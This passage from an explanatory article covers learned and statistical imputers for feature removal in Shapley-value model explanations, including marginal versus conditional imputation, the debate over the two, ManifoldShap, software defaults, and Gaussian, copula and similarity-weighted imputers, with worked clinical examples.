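# Learned imputers for removing features in model explanations, from tabular data to recurrent networks for time series

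## What an imputer does when a prediction is explained

An imputer is a procedure that fills in missing parts of a model's input. Analysts use imputers to repair incomplete datasets, but imputers can also help explain a model's prediction. To explain a prediction, people hide some of the inputs, fill the gaps with the imputer's values, and measure how much the model's output changes.

Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, used first-day vital signs from 51,598 intensive-care admissions to build models that estimate a patient's risk of dying, then broke down one model's predictions by vital sign. In a similar study, *Machine learning-based on model for explain risk of 24-hour death*, systolic blood pressure before arrival at hospital was among the nine most influential inputs, and higher readings generally lowered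 the predicted risk. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 30% for one patient may want to know how much of it comes from the patient's low blood pressure. The doctor could compare the 30% with the risk the model would predict if nobody had taken the blood pressure. But most models need a value for every input, so someone has to fill in a number for the missing reading, and the difference between the two risks depends on that number.

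### From a model to a value function

A model, written $f$, is a function that turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output, here a probability of death. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction. For example, low blood pressure might add nine percentage points to a patient's predicted risk.

The most popular way to compute attributions comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how people who earn something together might divide it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. If we know the profit for every group of employees, we can work out a fair payment for each employee. In a model explanation, features replace employees and the prediction replaces profit. A coalition, written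 $S$, is the set of features treated as known, and the remaining features count as removed.

The value function $v(S)$ plays the part of the profit table. It is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, write it as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right],$$

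the average prediction over all cases that share this patient's values on the features in $S$. Two coalitions need no special work. With every feature known, $v(\text{all})$ is simply the model's own prediction $f(x)$. With nothing known, $v(\text{none})$ is the average prediction over the population, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also sets out. Every coalition in between has a gap in it. A model accepts a full list of numbers, whereas a value function accepts a set of features, and the imputer is what connects them.

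### The Shapley formula

Given $v(S)$ for every coalition, the Shapley value of feature $j$ among $M$ features is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The formula averages the change in expected output when feature $j$ is added to each coalition $S$ that does not contain it, weighting each change by the fraction. If the features become known one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

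An invented example with three features shows the arithmetic. The patient is 71 years old, with a heart rate of 118 and a systolic blood pressure of 84. The example uses the following value function.

| Known features | $v(S)$, risk of death |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 14% |
| Heart rate | 16% |
| Blood pressure | 18% |
| Age, heart rate | 20% |
| Age, blood pressure | 22% |
| Heart rate, blood pressure | 26% |
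| All three | 30% |

Blood pressure adds 8 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes last, each with a weight of one third. It adds 8 points after age alone and 10 after heart rate alone, each with a weight of one sixth. The weighted average is 9 points. The same calculation gives 7 points for heart rate and 4 for age.

These three numbers add up to 20 points, exactly the gap between the patient's 30% and the average 10%. This is no accident of the example. Shapley values always satisfy a property known as efficiency:

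$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none}).$$

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing the total has this property and three others. Features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never changes $v$ gets nothing (dummy). If one game is a weighted sum of others, each feature's share in it is the same weighted sum of its shares in the others (linearity).

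Hiding only blood pressure and recording the drop in the prediction can miss its contribution, which is why the explanation goes through all the coalitions. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the problem with a model that computes "A or B", where both inputs are 1. The output is 1, and it stays 1 when either input is hidden because the other is still 1. Removing one input at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, although together they fully determine the output. With both inputs hidden and all four combinations equally likely, the expected output is 3/4, and learning that either input is 1 raises it to 1. The Shapley formula gives each input 1/8, and the two shares add up to the difference of 1/4.

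### Estimating the value of one coalition

Nobody hands the analyst a table of $v(S)$. The usual way to estimate an entry is Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces an expectation with an average over random draws. For a coalition $S$ and $K$ draws,

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\; x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the patient's real values on the known features, and $x^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ for the imputer's $k$-th set of values for the removed ones. For the coalition of age and heart rate, with five draws, the steps are these:

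1. Keep the patient's age of 71 and heart rate of 118. Discard the blood pressure of 84.
2. Let the imputer supply five blood pressures, say 96, 104, 118, 131 and 142.
3. Run the model five times, each time on age 71, heart rate 118 and one of the five pressures. Suppose the outputs are 27%, 24%, 18%, 16% and 15%.
4. Average the outputs. The result is 20%, the table's entry for age and heart rate.

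The method averages the model's outputs, not the imputed values, and this matters for any nonlinear model. The five imputed pressures have a mean of about 118, and the model's output at 118 is 18%, two percentage points below the average of the five runs. The output at the mean is lower because it misses the steep rise in risk at low pressures.

When a coalition leaves out several features, each draw must include a value for each one. For the coalition containing only age, each draw is a heart rate and a blood pressure drawn together.

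Five draws are too few for real use. The outputs above have a standard deviation of about five points, so their average has a standard error of a little over two. A thousand draws would bring that below 0.2. But the number of model runs grows quickly with the number of features, because $M$ features have $2^M$ coalitions, and all but two of them need the imputer. Olsen and Christensen's simulation has eight features, so 254 coalitions need it. At a thousand draws each, explaining one prediction would take 254,000 model runs.

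For larger problems, analysts evaluate only some of the coalitions. Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression on the coalitions' values, so KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates them by fitting that regression to a random sample of coalitions. In their paper on the *shapr* software package, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report that better sampling and weighting can match standard KernelSHAP with only 5% to 50% of the coalitions. Sampling reduces the number of table entries to estimate but doesn't change how the imputer estimates each one.

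### The fills, from a zero to a learned distribution

Software libraries let the user swap the imputer. *shapiq* (2024), a Python library for Shapley values and related scores, has separate "imputer" objects for different kinds of fill, and the user passes one to the routine that computes the explanation. These are the main options for the patient above when blood pressure is removed.

| Fill | What goes in the gap | Estimate of $v$(age, heart rate) |
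|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | One model run |
| Mean | The average blood pressure in the data | One model run |
| Value copied from another record | The blood pressure of one other patient | One model run |
| Values copied from many random records | The blood pressures of $K$ other patients, whatever their age and heart rate | Average of $K$ runs |
| Draws from a learned conditional distribution | $K$ blood pressures that are plausible at age 71 with a heart rate of 118 | Average of $K$ runs |

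Zero and the mean are fixed values that the analyst chooses in advance. For images, analysts often use a grey patch instead. The meaning of zero depends on how someone coded the data. Chen and colleagues point out that a zero for sex stands for "male" in one dataset and "female" in another.

When an imputer replaces removed features with values copied from a single record, the explanation compares two cases. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) applies this to house prices, following valuers who price a home by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently. The attributions break down the difference in predicted price between the two homes. A feature that has the same value for both homes gets an attribution of zero, and swapping the homes reverses the sign of every attribution.

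Marginal imputation fills removed features from their overall distribution by copying values from many random records, ignoring the values of the known features. Chen and colleagues note that the resulting Shapley values equal the average of the attributions from comparing the case with each record in turn. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a cruder random fill that draws every removed feature uniformly from its possible values, so a rare blood pressure is as likely as a common one.

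Conditional imputation draws values for the removed features from their distribution given the known ones. The imputer usually has to learn this distribution, because the data seldom contain enough exact matches for the known features. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone else in a dataset will share. Olsen and Christensen list three solutions: borrow from records that nearly match, assume a mathematical form for the joint distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian, or train a flexible generator, a learned model that draws random samples of the removed features. Time series need their own imputers because a gap in a sequence has values before it and often after it.

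The fill also determines the baseline, $v(\text{none})$. By efficiency, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and this baseline for all of these options, but the baseline is the average prediction only when the fills follow the data's own distribution. If every feature is filled with zero, the baseline is the model's output for a patient whose age, pulse and blood pressure are all zero. Even two fills drawn from the same data can produce very different attributions. For one home of 1,360 square feet, Xu and colleagues found that the size lowered the predicted price by 97,000 dollars with marginal imputation and by 316,000 dollars with conditional imputation.

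### Retraining instead of filling

In an early method, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, retrained the classifier for each subset of features instead of using an imputer. To find a patient's prediction without blood pressure, they would fit a new model to data without that column and apply it to the patient. This avoids working through possible values for the hidden features.

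Retraining requires a separate model for each coalition, about a million of them for twenty features. Chen and colleagues also object that the retrained models are not the one the doctor is using. A model trained without blood pressure may rely more on heart rate to compensate, and differences between the two models then reflect what the data contain more than how the original model behaves. Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped retraining in their 2010 paper and averaged over filled-in values instead. Surrogate regression, a later, related method, trains one additional model to predict $v(S)$ directly for every coalition, without imputed samples.

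### Three choices behind an explanation

Explanation methods that don't use Shapley values can also use an imputer. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that three choices are enough to describe each of 26 explanation methods: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it studies, and how it summarises the results. The behaviour can be the prediction for one patient, as above, or the model's error on that patient or on a whole dataset. The summary can be a Shapley value for each feature, the drop when each feature is hidden on its own, or a short list of the features that matter most.

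The imputer belongs to the first choice, where Covert and colleagues require that a removed feature's real value have no effect on the result. Some popular methods don't meet this requirement. Blurring part of a photograph hides fine detail but leaves a mountain recognisable. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around one prediction, replaces a removed value in a table with a draw that depends on the original value. For a yes-or-no feature, it always switches to the opposite answer, which reveals the original.

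The three choices can be combined freely, and some methods with different names are closely related. Occlusion, an early technique for images, sets a patch of pixels to zero and records the change in the prediction. Prediction Difference Analysis also records this change, but it replaces the removed pixels with values drawn to fit the surrounding ones. In Covert and colleagues' scheme, the two methods differ only in how they replace the removed pixels.

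## Marginal and conditional imputation answer different questions

If the features are statistically independent, marginal and conditional imputation draw from the same distribution and give the same attributions. But features in real datasets are seldom independent, and the attributions can then differ widely, even for a model with two inputs.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. The model is $f = 2x_1$, so it does not use $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, which leaves a difference of 2 to divide between the features.

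| Known features | $v(S)$, marginal | $v(S)$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Only the row for $x_2$ differs. Marginal imputation draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution, which has a mean of 0, so the expected output is 0. Conditional imputation draws $x_1$ from its distribution given $x_2 = 1$, which has a mean of 0.8, so the expected output is 1.6.

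With two features, a Shapley value is the plain average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Marginal imputation gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-0) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0.$$

Conditional imputation gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-1.6) = 1.2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.6-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0.8.$$

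So $x_2$ gets 40% of the credit for a prediction that doesn't depend on it. For a general correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions at this input are $2-\rho$ and $\rho$. They match the marginal ones at $\rho = 0$ and approach an even split as $\rho$ approaches 1.

This does not breach the dummy property in Shapley's theorem, which applies to the value function $v$ rather than the model $f$. Learning $x_2$ changes $v$ even though changing $x_2$ never changes $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore state a separate dummy property for the model, which conditional imputation fails. In their regression on records of 442 diabetes patients, the model used only three of the ten features, but conditional imputation still gave the other seven non-zero attributions.

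### Two models that never disagree

Marginal imputation has the opposite problem. Suppose $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, perhaps because someone stored the same measurement in two columns, and both still have a mean of 0. Compare the models $2x_1$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$. When both features equal $t$, both models output $2t$, so their outputs match on every real case. Their explanations at (1, 1) are as follows.

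| Model | Imputation | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | Marginal | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | Marginal | 5 | −3 | (5, −3) |
| $2x_1$ | Conditional | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | Conditional | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |

The marginal figures of 5 and −3 come from running the model on inputs such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Such inputs are called off-distribution, or often "off-manifold" in the literature, because they combine feature values that rarely or never occur together in the data. For any number $c$, the model $2x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ fits the data equally well and has marginal attributions of $2+c$ and $-c$. The figures 5 and −3 correspond to $c = 3$, while $c = -2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$. The training data cannot determine $c$, so the marginal explanation depends on the value that training happened to produce.

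*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this point. When a few underlying quantities generate many features, the features obey constraints, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ in this example. Adding the left side of such a constraint to any of the model's inputs doesn't change its predictions on real data, because the added term is zero there. Conditional attributions don't change either, because they use the model's outputs only on real data.

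### How one method came to have two definitions

Both versions are older than SHAP, the framework and software package that made Shapley values popular for explaining models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already defined $v(S)$ with a conditional expectation, and in 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick had proposed drawing the removed features independently of the known ones. The dispute grew out of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP, which defined $v(S)$ with the conditional expectation. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, their KernelSHAP algorithm assumed that the features were independent and used marginal imputation instead.

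Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this substitution as an approximation and tried to improve it by extending KernelSHAP with estimates of the conditional distribution. Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that Lundberg and Lee had computed the right quantity and that only their definition was wrong, which implies that a better estimate of the conditional expectation makes the explanation worse.

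### Learning a value and setting a value

Aas and colleagues argue that $v(S)$ should stand in for the prediction when we know only the features in $S$, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In the first worked example, if we know only that $x_2 = 1$, the best guess of the output is 1.6, with an expected squared error of 1.44. The marginal guess of 0 has an expected squared error of 4, so 1.6 better describes what $x_2$ reveals about the prediction.

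Janzing and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe what the inputs do to the output, which is different from what they reveal about it. A doctor who learns that a patient's blood pressure is low may also expect a fast heart rate. But if the doctor types a lower blood pressure into the model's input form, the number in the heart-rate field stays where it was. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ instead of observing them, and

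$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output and $X_{\bar S}$ follows its overall distribution. This is the marginal value function. The removed features keep their dependence on one another and lose only their link to the known ones. For the model $2x_1$, setting $x_2$ does nothing, so an attribution of zero is correct.

Janzing and colleagues separate the patient's real blood pressure from the number that enters the computer, so they need no theory of how blood pressure affects heart rate. The only causal fact they use is that the inputs determine the output. This limits the causal reading, because if a drug raised the patient's actual blood pressure, the heart rate might change too, and marginal imputation would miss that change's effect on the predicted risk. Other researchers have built Shapley values around causal relations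 between the real-world features. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that those methods need a causal diagram, which analysts rarely have.

Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it is weak. They compared marginal and conditional attributions for linear models with a benchmark, each feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean. The marginal attributions were closer to the benchmark on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human activity. For a linear model, however, that benchmark is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the conditional attributions could not have been closer.

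### What happens off the data

The main objection to setting inputs one at a time is that it creates cases absent from the model's training data. Frye and colleagues regard this as the clearest reason to avoid marginal imputation, because a neural network can produce erratic outputs for such cases, and the explanation then averages over those outputs.

One of their experiments shows how this can hide a bias. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex feature. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

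Marginal imputation correctly gives zero for the sex field, since the penalty had removed the network's direct response to it. That result is enough for an auditor checking whether the network uses the field directly, but it would mislead one checking whether the network still treats men and women differently, because other features can reveal a person's sex.

Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of them, all the features lay near 0 or all lay near 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features lay near the opposite value from the remaining fifteen. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations failed in about a quarter of cases at the lowest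 noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

This scoring rule tends to favor conditional imputation because it concerns what makes a point unusual in the data, not how the detector works internally. It is harder to dismiss the diagnosis that marginal imputation often combined features near 0 with features near 1, turning ordinary points into outliers. The detector's outputs on these combined points were very different from its outputs on real data.

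Supporters of marginal imputation answer the broader complaint by pointing out that $2x_1$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$ are different functions, which will give different outputs if the two columns ever stop matching, for example because one sensor fails. A developer would want to know that in advance. Chen and colleagues make a similar case for debugging in their 2022 survey, where they note that marginal attributions can reveal whether a model uses weight or body mass index, whereas conditional ones spread credit over both. Frye and colleagues respond that random splices are not a controlled study of a model's formula. Their objection is stronger for neural networks than for linear models, because the splices recover a linear model's coefficients exactly.

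### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions should depend on what the user wants to learn, since neither is right in general. Marginal attributions are true to the model because they follow the function it computes, while conditional attributions are true to the data because they also follow the relations between features.

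Chen and colleagues' example of when an explanation should reflect the model is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and then set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default much more than following the conditional ranking. They explain that this happens because, in a linear model, the marginal attribution measures exactly how much the output changes when a feature is set to its mean. The experiment is therefore more of an illustration than a test, but it does show that some applicants who followed the conditional ranking would be changing features the model doesn't use.

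To show when explanations should reflect the data, they used an example from biology, where researchers care about the genes rather than one particular model. They took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that drops many features. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions. When several genes carry nearly the same information, a Lasso may keep one and drop the rest, and conditional imputation gives the dropped genes some of the credit. Changing the model can partly achieve the same result. An elastic net is a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, so its marginal attributions also spread the credit.

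An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports the "true to the data" label. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about their use of other drugs. They fitted a separate model to each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions, averaged over the data, of a single model trained on all ten features. This agreement is expected mathematically for a model that has learned the true probabilities, because its conditional $v(S)$ is the probability of the outcome given the features in $S$.

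Conditional attributions can also be interpreted through hypothesis tests. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) test whether learning feature $j$ changes the distribution of the model's output when the features in $S$ are already known. For binary classification, they prove that the difference $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$ bounds the test's expected p-value.

Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model suits most uses of explanation. Their distinction between explaining the model and explaining the data resolves much of the disagreement, since the two sides were often answering different questions, but both methods keep their problems. Explaining the model still requires running it on impossible inputs, and the conditional distributions must still be estimated to explain the data.

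### Objections to both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional imputation a "catch-22". Their example against marginal imputation is a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. If the first two values are known and the third comes from a random record, the third almost certainly won't equal their product.

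They argue against conditional imputation by showing that its attributions depend on which columns the analyst lists as features. If we add a third column that copies $x_2$ to the first worked example and leave the model as $2x_1$, the conditional attribution of $x_1$ drops from 1.2 to 0.93, while $x_2$ and its copy get 0.53 each. The two columns the model doesn't use now have a larger combined attribution, 1.06, than the only one it does use. Two auditors could therefore report different attributions for the same model because one of them kept a redundant column.

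Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The model didn't use body mass index, but including it in the conditional explanation gave it some of the credit and reduced the importance of the other features. They see this as a possible advantage. If a company has removed a sensitive feature from its model, an auditor can add the feature back to the explanation and see whether the model relies on it indirectly. They concede that simpler tools, such as a correlation analysis, can also do this.

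Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Shapley's uniqueness theorem holds once $v$ is fixed but doesn't determine which $v$ to use, and different choices lead to very different attributions. They find the conditional version especially fragile when it is estimated from exact matches in the data. If no other record shares any value with the case being explained, every coalition of one or more features matches only that case. The first feature added then receives all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does.

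This problem comes from exact matching, not from the conditional expectation itself, and the estimators that Aas and colleagues use avoid it. But replacing exact matching introduces a choice that can affect the attributions. When Sundararajan and Najmi counted close records as matches, the attributions changed depending on how close the records had to be.

Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, is the single-record fill from the house-price comparison. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a certain set of properties, which refer to the model and not just to $v$. They require the user to choose the comparison record and consider this flexibility useful. For example, comparing a rejected loan applicant with a record of the same age gives age no credit and limits the explanation to things the applicant can change. They acknowledge that the method still produces unrealistic mixtures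 of two records.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that two features can receive unequal attributions even when the model treats them identically. One example is $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is usually 2 and $x_2$ is usually 1, then $x_2$ gets more credit at the input (2, 2). Janzing and colleagues see no problem with this, because the attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and the more unusual value contributes more to that difference.

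Some of Kumar and colleagues' criticisms apply even when the features are independent, so choosing a different imputer can't resolve them. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For the product of 10, 1 and 0.1, each attribution is one third. A positive attribution also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. In their example, the score is $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is standard normal. At $x = 1$ the attribution is +2, but the score is already at its peak, so any change to $x$ lowers it.

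### Keeping marginal draws near the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the known features as Janzing and colleagues do, but ignores completed inputs that fall outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible cases:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}\right].$$

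An analyst can estimate this with marginal draws and a classifier $\hat g$ that outputs nearly 1 for plausible inputs and nearly 0 for implausible ones. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input completed with the $k$-th draw, then

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k f(x^{(k)})\,\hat g(x^{(k)})}{\sum_k \hat g(x^{(k)})}.$$

The region might contain every point where the data's density exceeds a threshold, or be the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. If two models differ by at most some amount inside the region, their values of $v(S)$ differ by at most that amount, no matter how much the models differ outside it.

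Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output is $x_1$. Across 500 explained predictions, $x_2$, which the model does not use, never got the larger attribution with unrestricted interventional draws. It did for 4% of the points with ManifoldShap and for more than 30% with conditional imputation. They then changed the model to depend strongly on $x_2$, but only outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. After this change, $x_2$ got the larger attribution for more than half of the points with unrestricted draws and for about 10% with ManifoldShap.

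They also imitated other researchers' attack for hiding discrimination. Using COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, they built a classifier that relied only on race for plausible inputs. For implausible inputs, it relied on two invented columns that correlated with race. Both marginal and conditional attributions ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap, because the region it used was also the region where the classifier relied on race.

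This compromise can still give credit to unused features. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always nearly equal, so that $\mathcal{Z}$ is a narrow band around the line $x_1 = x_2$. For the model $5x_1 - 3x_2$, the band excludes nearly all the draws that would have produced 5 and −3, and the attributions at (1, 1) become roughly (1, 1). But the attributions for the model $2x_1$ also become roughly (1, 1), so the unused feature gets half the credit again. Widening the region can reduce this problem, but it brings the results closer to ordinary marginal attributions, with their off-distribution inputs. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave open how best to choose the region. They can guarantee a zero for an unused feature only if the region restricts each feature separately, which is not the case when features are strongly correlated.

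### What the software computes

Most users get whichever version their software computes by default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP package's method for tree-based models, use marginal imputation by default. KernelSHAP has always used it. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Janzing and colleagues note that the SHAP developers had already changed the package's tree explainer in line with the paper's argument.

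TreeSHAP also has a "path-dependent" option, which estimates $v(S)$ from the number of training cases that reached each branch of a tree. Chen and colleagues class it as conditional in their 2022 survey, but it is a rough approximation. In the LSD experiment, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's results were closer to the marginal attributions than to the conditional ones.

The R package *shapr* grew out of work by Aas and colleagues and is built for conditional estimation. For the model $2x_1$ in the first worked example, SHAP's marginal calculation gives attributions of 2 and 0, while a Gaussian estimator in *shapr* gives about 1.2 and 0.8. Both packages label the results Shapley values, so a published attribution is hard to interpret unless the publication specifies which imputation was used.

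## How missing features are filled in for tabular data

A model with $M$ features has $2^M$ coalitions, and conditional imputation needs a different distribution for almost every one. The exceptions are the full coalition and the empty coalition, and analysts usually take the average outcome in the training data for the latter. For the hospital patient, the imputer must be able to draw blood pressure given age and heart rate, age and heart rate given blood pressure, and so on. The analyst has to estimate 6 distributions for three features, 254 for eight and 16,382 for fourteen, all from one table of records.

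Some methods assume a formula for the joint distribution of all the features, from which every conditional distribution follows. Others make a new estimate for each coalition, or train one network that takes the coalition as part of its input. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) also separates the methods that draw samples from those that use regression to predict $v(S)$ directly.

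### Assuming a Gaussian distribution

The simplest conditional imputer of Aas and colleagues assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Such a distribution depends only on the mean of each feature, collected in a vector $\mu$, and on the variances and covariances, collected in a matrix $\Sigma$. If we split both into blocks for the known features $S$ and the removed features $\bar S$, the removed features given the known ones are again Gaussian. Let $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, the matrix of slopes from a linear regression of the removed features on the known ones. The conditional mean $m$ and covariance $C$ are then

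$$m = \mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad C = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

The mean is the removed features' overall average, shifted according to how far the known values lie from their own averages. The covariance is the removed features' overall covariance minus the part that the known features account for.

Suppose the hospital's patients have a mean age of 65 (standard deviation 15), a mean heart rate of 90 (20) and a mean systolic blood pressure of 125 (20). Age and heart rate are uncorrelated, while blood pressure has a correlation of 0.2 with age and −0.3 with heart rate. Our patient's age of 71 is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the heart rate of 118 is 1.4 standard deviations above. The expected blood pressure is then $0.2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 1.4 = -0.34$ standard deviations from its mean, or about 118. Knowing age and heart rate also reduces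 the variance of blood pressure by $0.2^2 + 0.3^2$, or 13%, which lowers the standard deviation from 20 to 18.7. The five pressures in the first worked example (96 to 142) are typical draws from this distribution.

This imputer requires little computation. The analyst estimates the $M(M+3)/2$ parameters in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ once (44 for eight features), and each coalition then needs only some matrix algebra.

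A Gaussian imputer assumes that the expected value of a removed feature changes linearly with the known ones, and that its spread is the same for every patient, even if blood pressure varies much more among patients with a fast heart rate. A Gaussian also has no limits, so the imputer can produce a negative length of stay. It can't handle categories such as sex or type of ward unless the analyst recodes each category as a yes-or-no column, which increases the number of features.

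Any other distribution with convenient conditional distributions could replace the Gaussian. Olsen and colleagues try two that are harder to fit than the Gaussian: the Burr distribution, which suits skewed data with only positive values, and the generalized hyperbolic distribution, which allows for skew and extreme values.

### Gaussian copulas

A copula describes how features depend on one another, separately from the distribution of each feature. Abe Sklar's 1959 theorem shows that every joint distribution can be split this way. Aas and colleagues' copula imputer keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes a Gaussian form only for the dependence.

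1. Convert every value to its percentile in the training data, and then to the value of a standard Gaussian at that percentile. A blood pressure at the 10th percentile becomes −1.28.
2. Estimate the covariance of the converted features and draw the removed ones with the Gaussian formulas above.
3. Convert the draws back. A draw of 0.52 lies at the 70th percentile, so the imputer returns the blood pressure at the 70th percentile of the training data.

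The imputed values therefore stay within the range of the data, and a skewed feature stays skewed. But the Gaussian form can misrepresent how features depend on each other. If a fast heart rate tended to go with both very low and very high blood pressure, the correlation might be close to zero, and the imputer would treat the two features as nearly unrelated.

The conversions add some computing time. When Olsen and colleagues explained 250 predictions from a model with eight features, drawing the samples took about six minutes of processor time with the copula imputer and under a minute and a half with the Gaussian imputer.

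### Copying values from similar records

Aas and colleagues' empirical imputer copies the removed features from training records, as marginal imputation does, but gives more weight to records that resemble the patient on the known features. It measures the distance between the patient $x$ and training record $x^{(i)}$ by

$$D_i^2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\,(x_S - x_S^{(i)})^\top\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - x_S^{(i)}),$$

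where $|S|$ is the number of known features. This is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences in standard deviations and allows for correlations. Each record gets the weight $w_i = \exp(-D_i^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the estimate is a weighted average of model outputs,

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, x_{\bar S}^{(i)})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Here are the weights of three records for our patient, whose known features are age 71 and heart rate 118. We calculate them with the standard deviations from the Gaussian example.

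| Record's age and heart rate | $D_i^2$ | Weight at $\sigma = 0.1$ | Weight at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 and 116 | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 68 and 112 | 0.065 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 56 and 118 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

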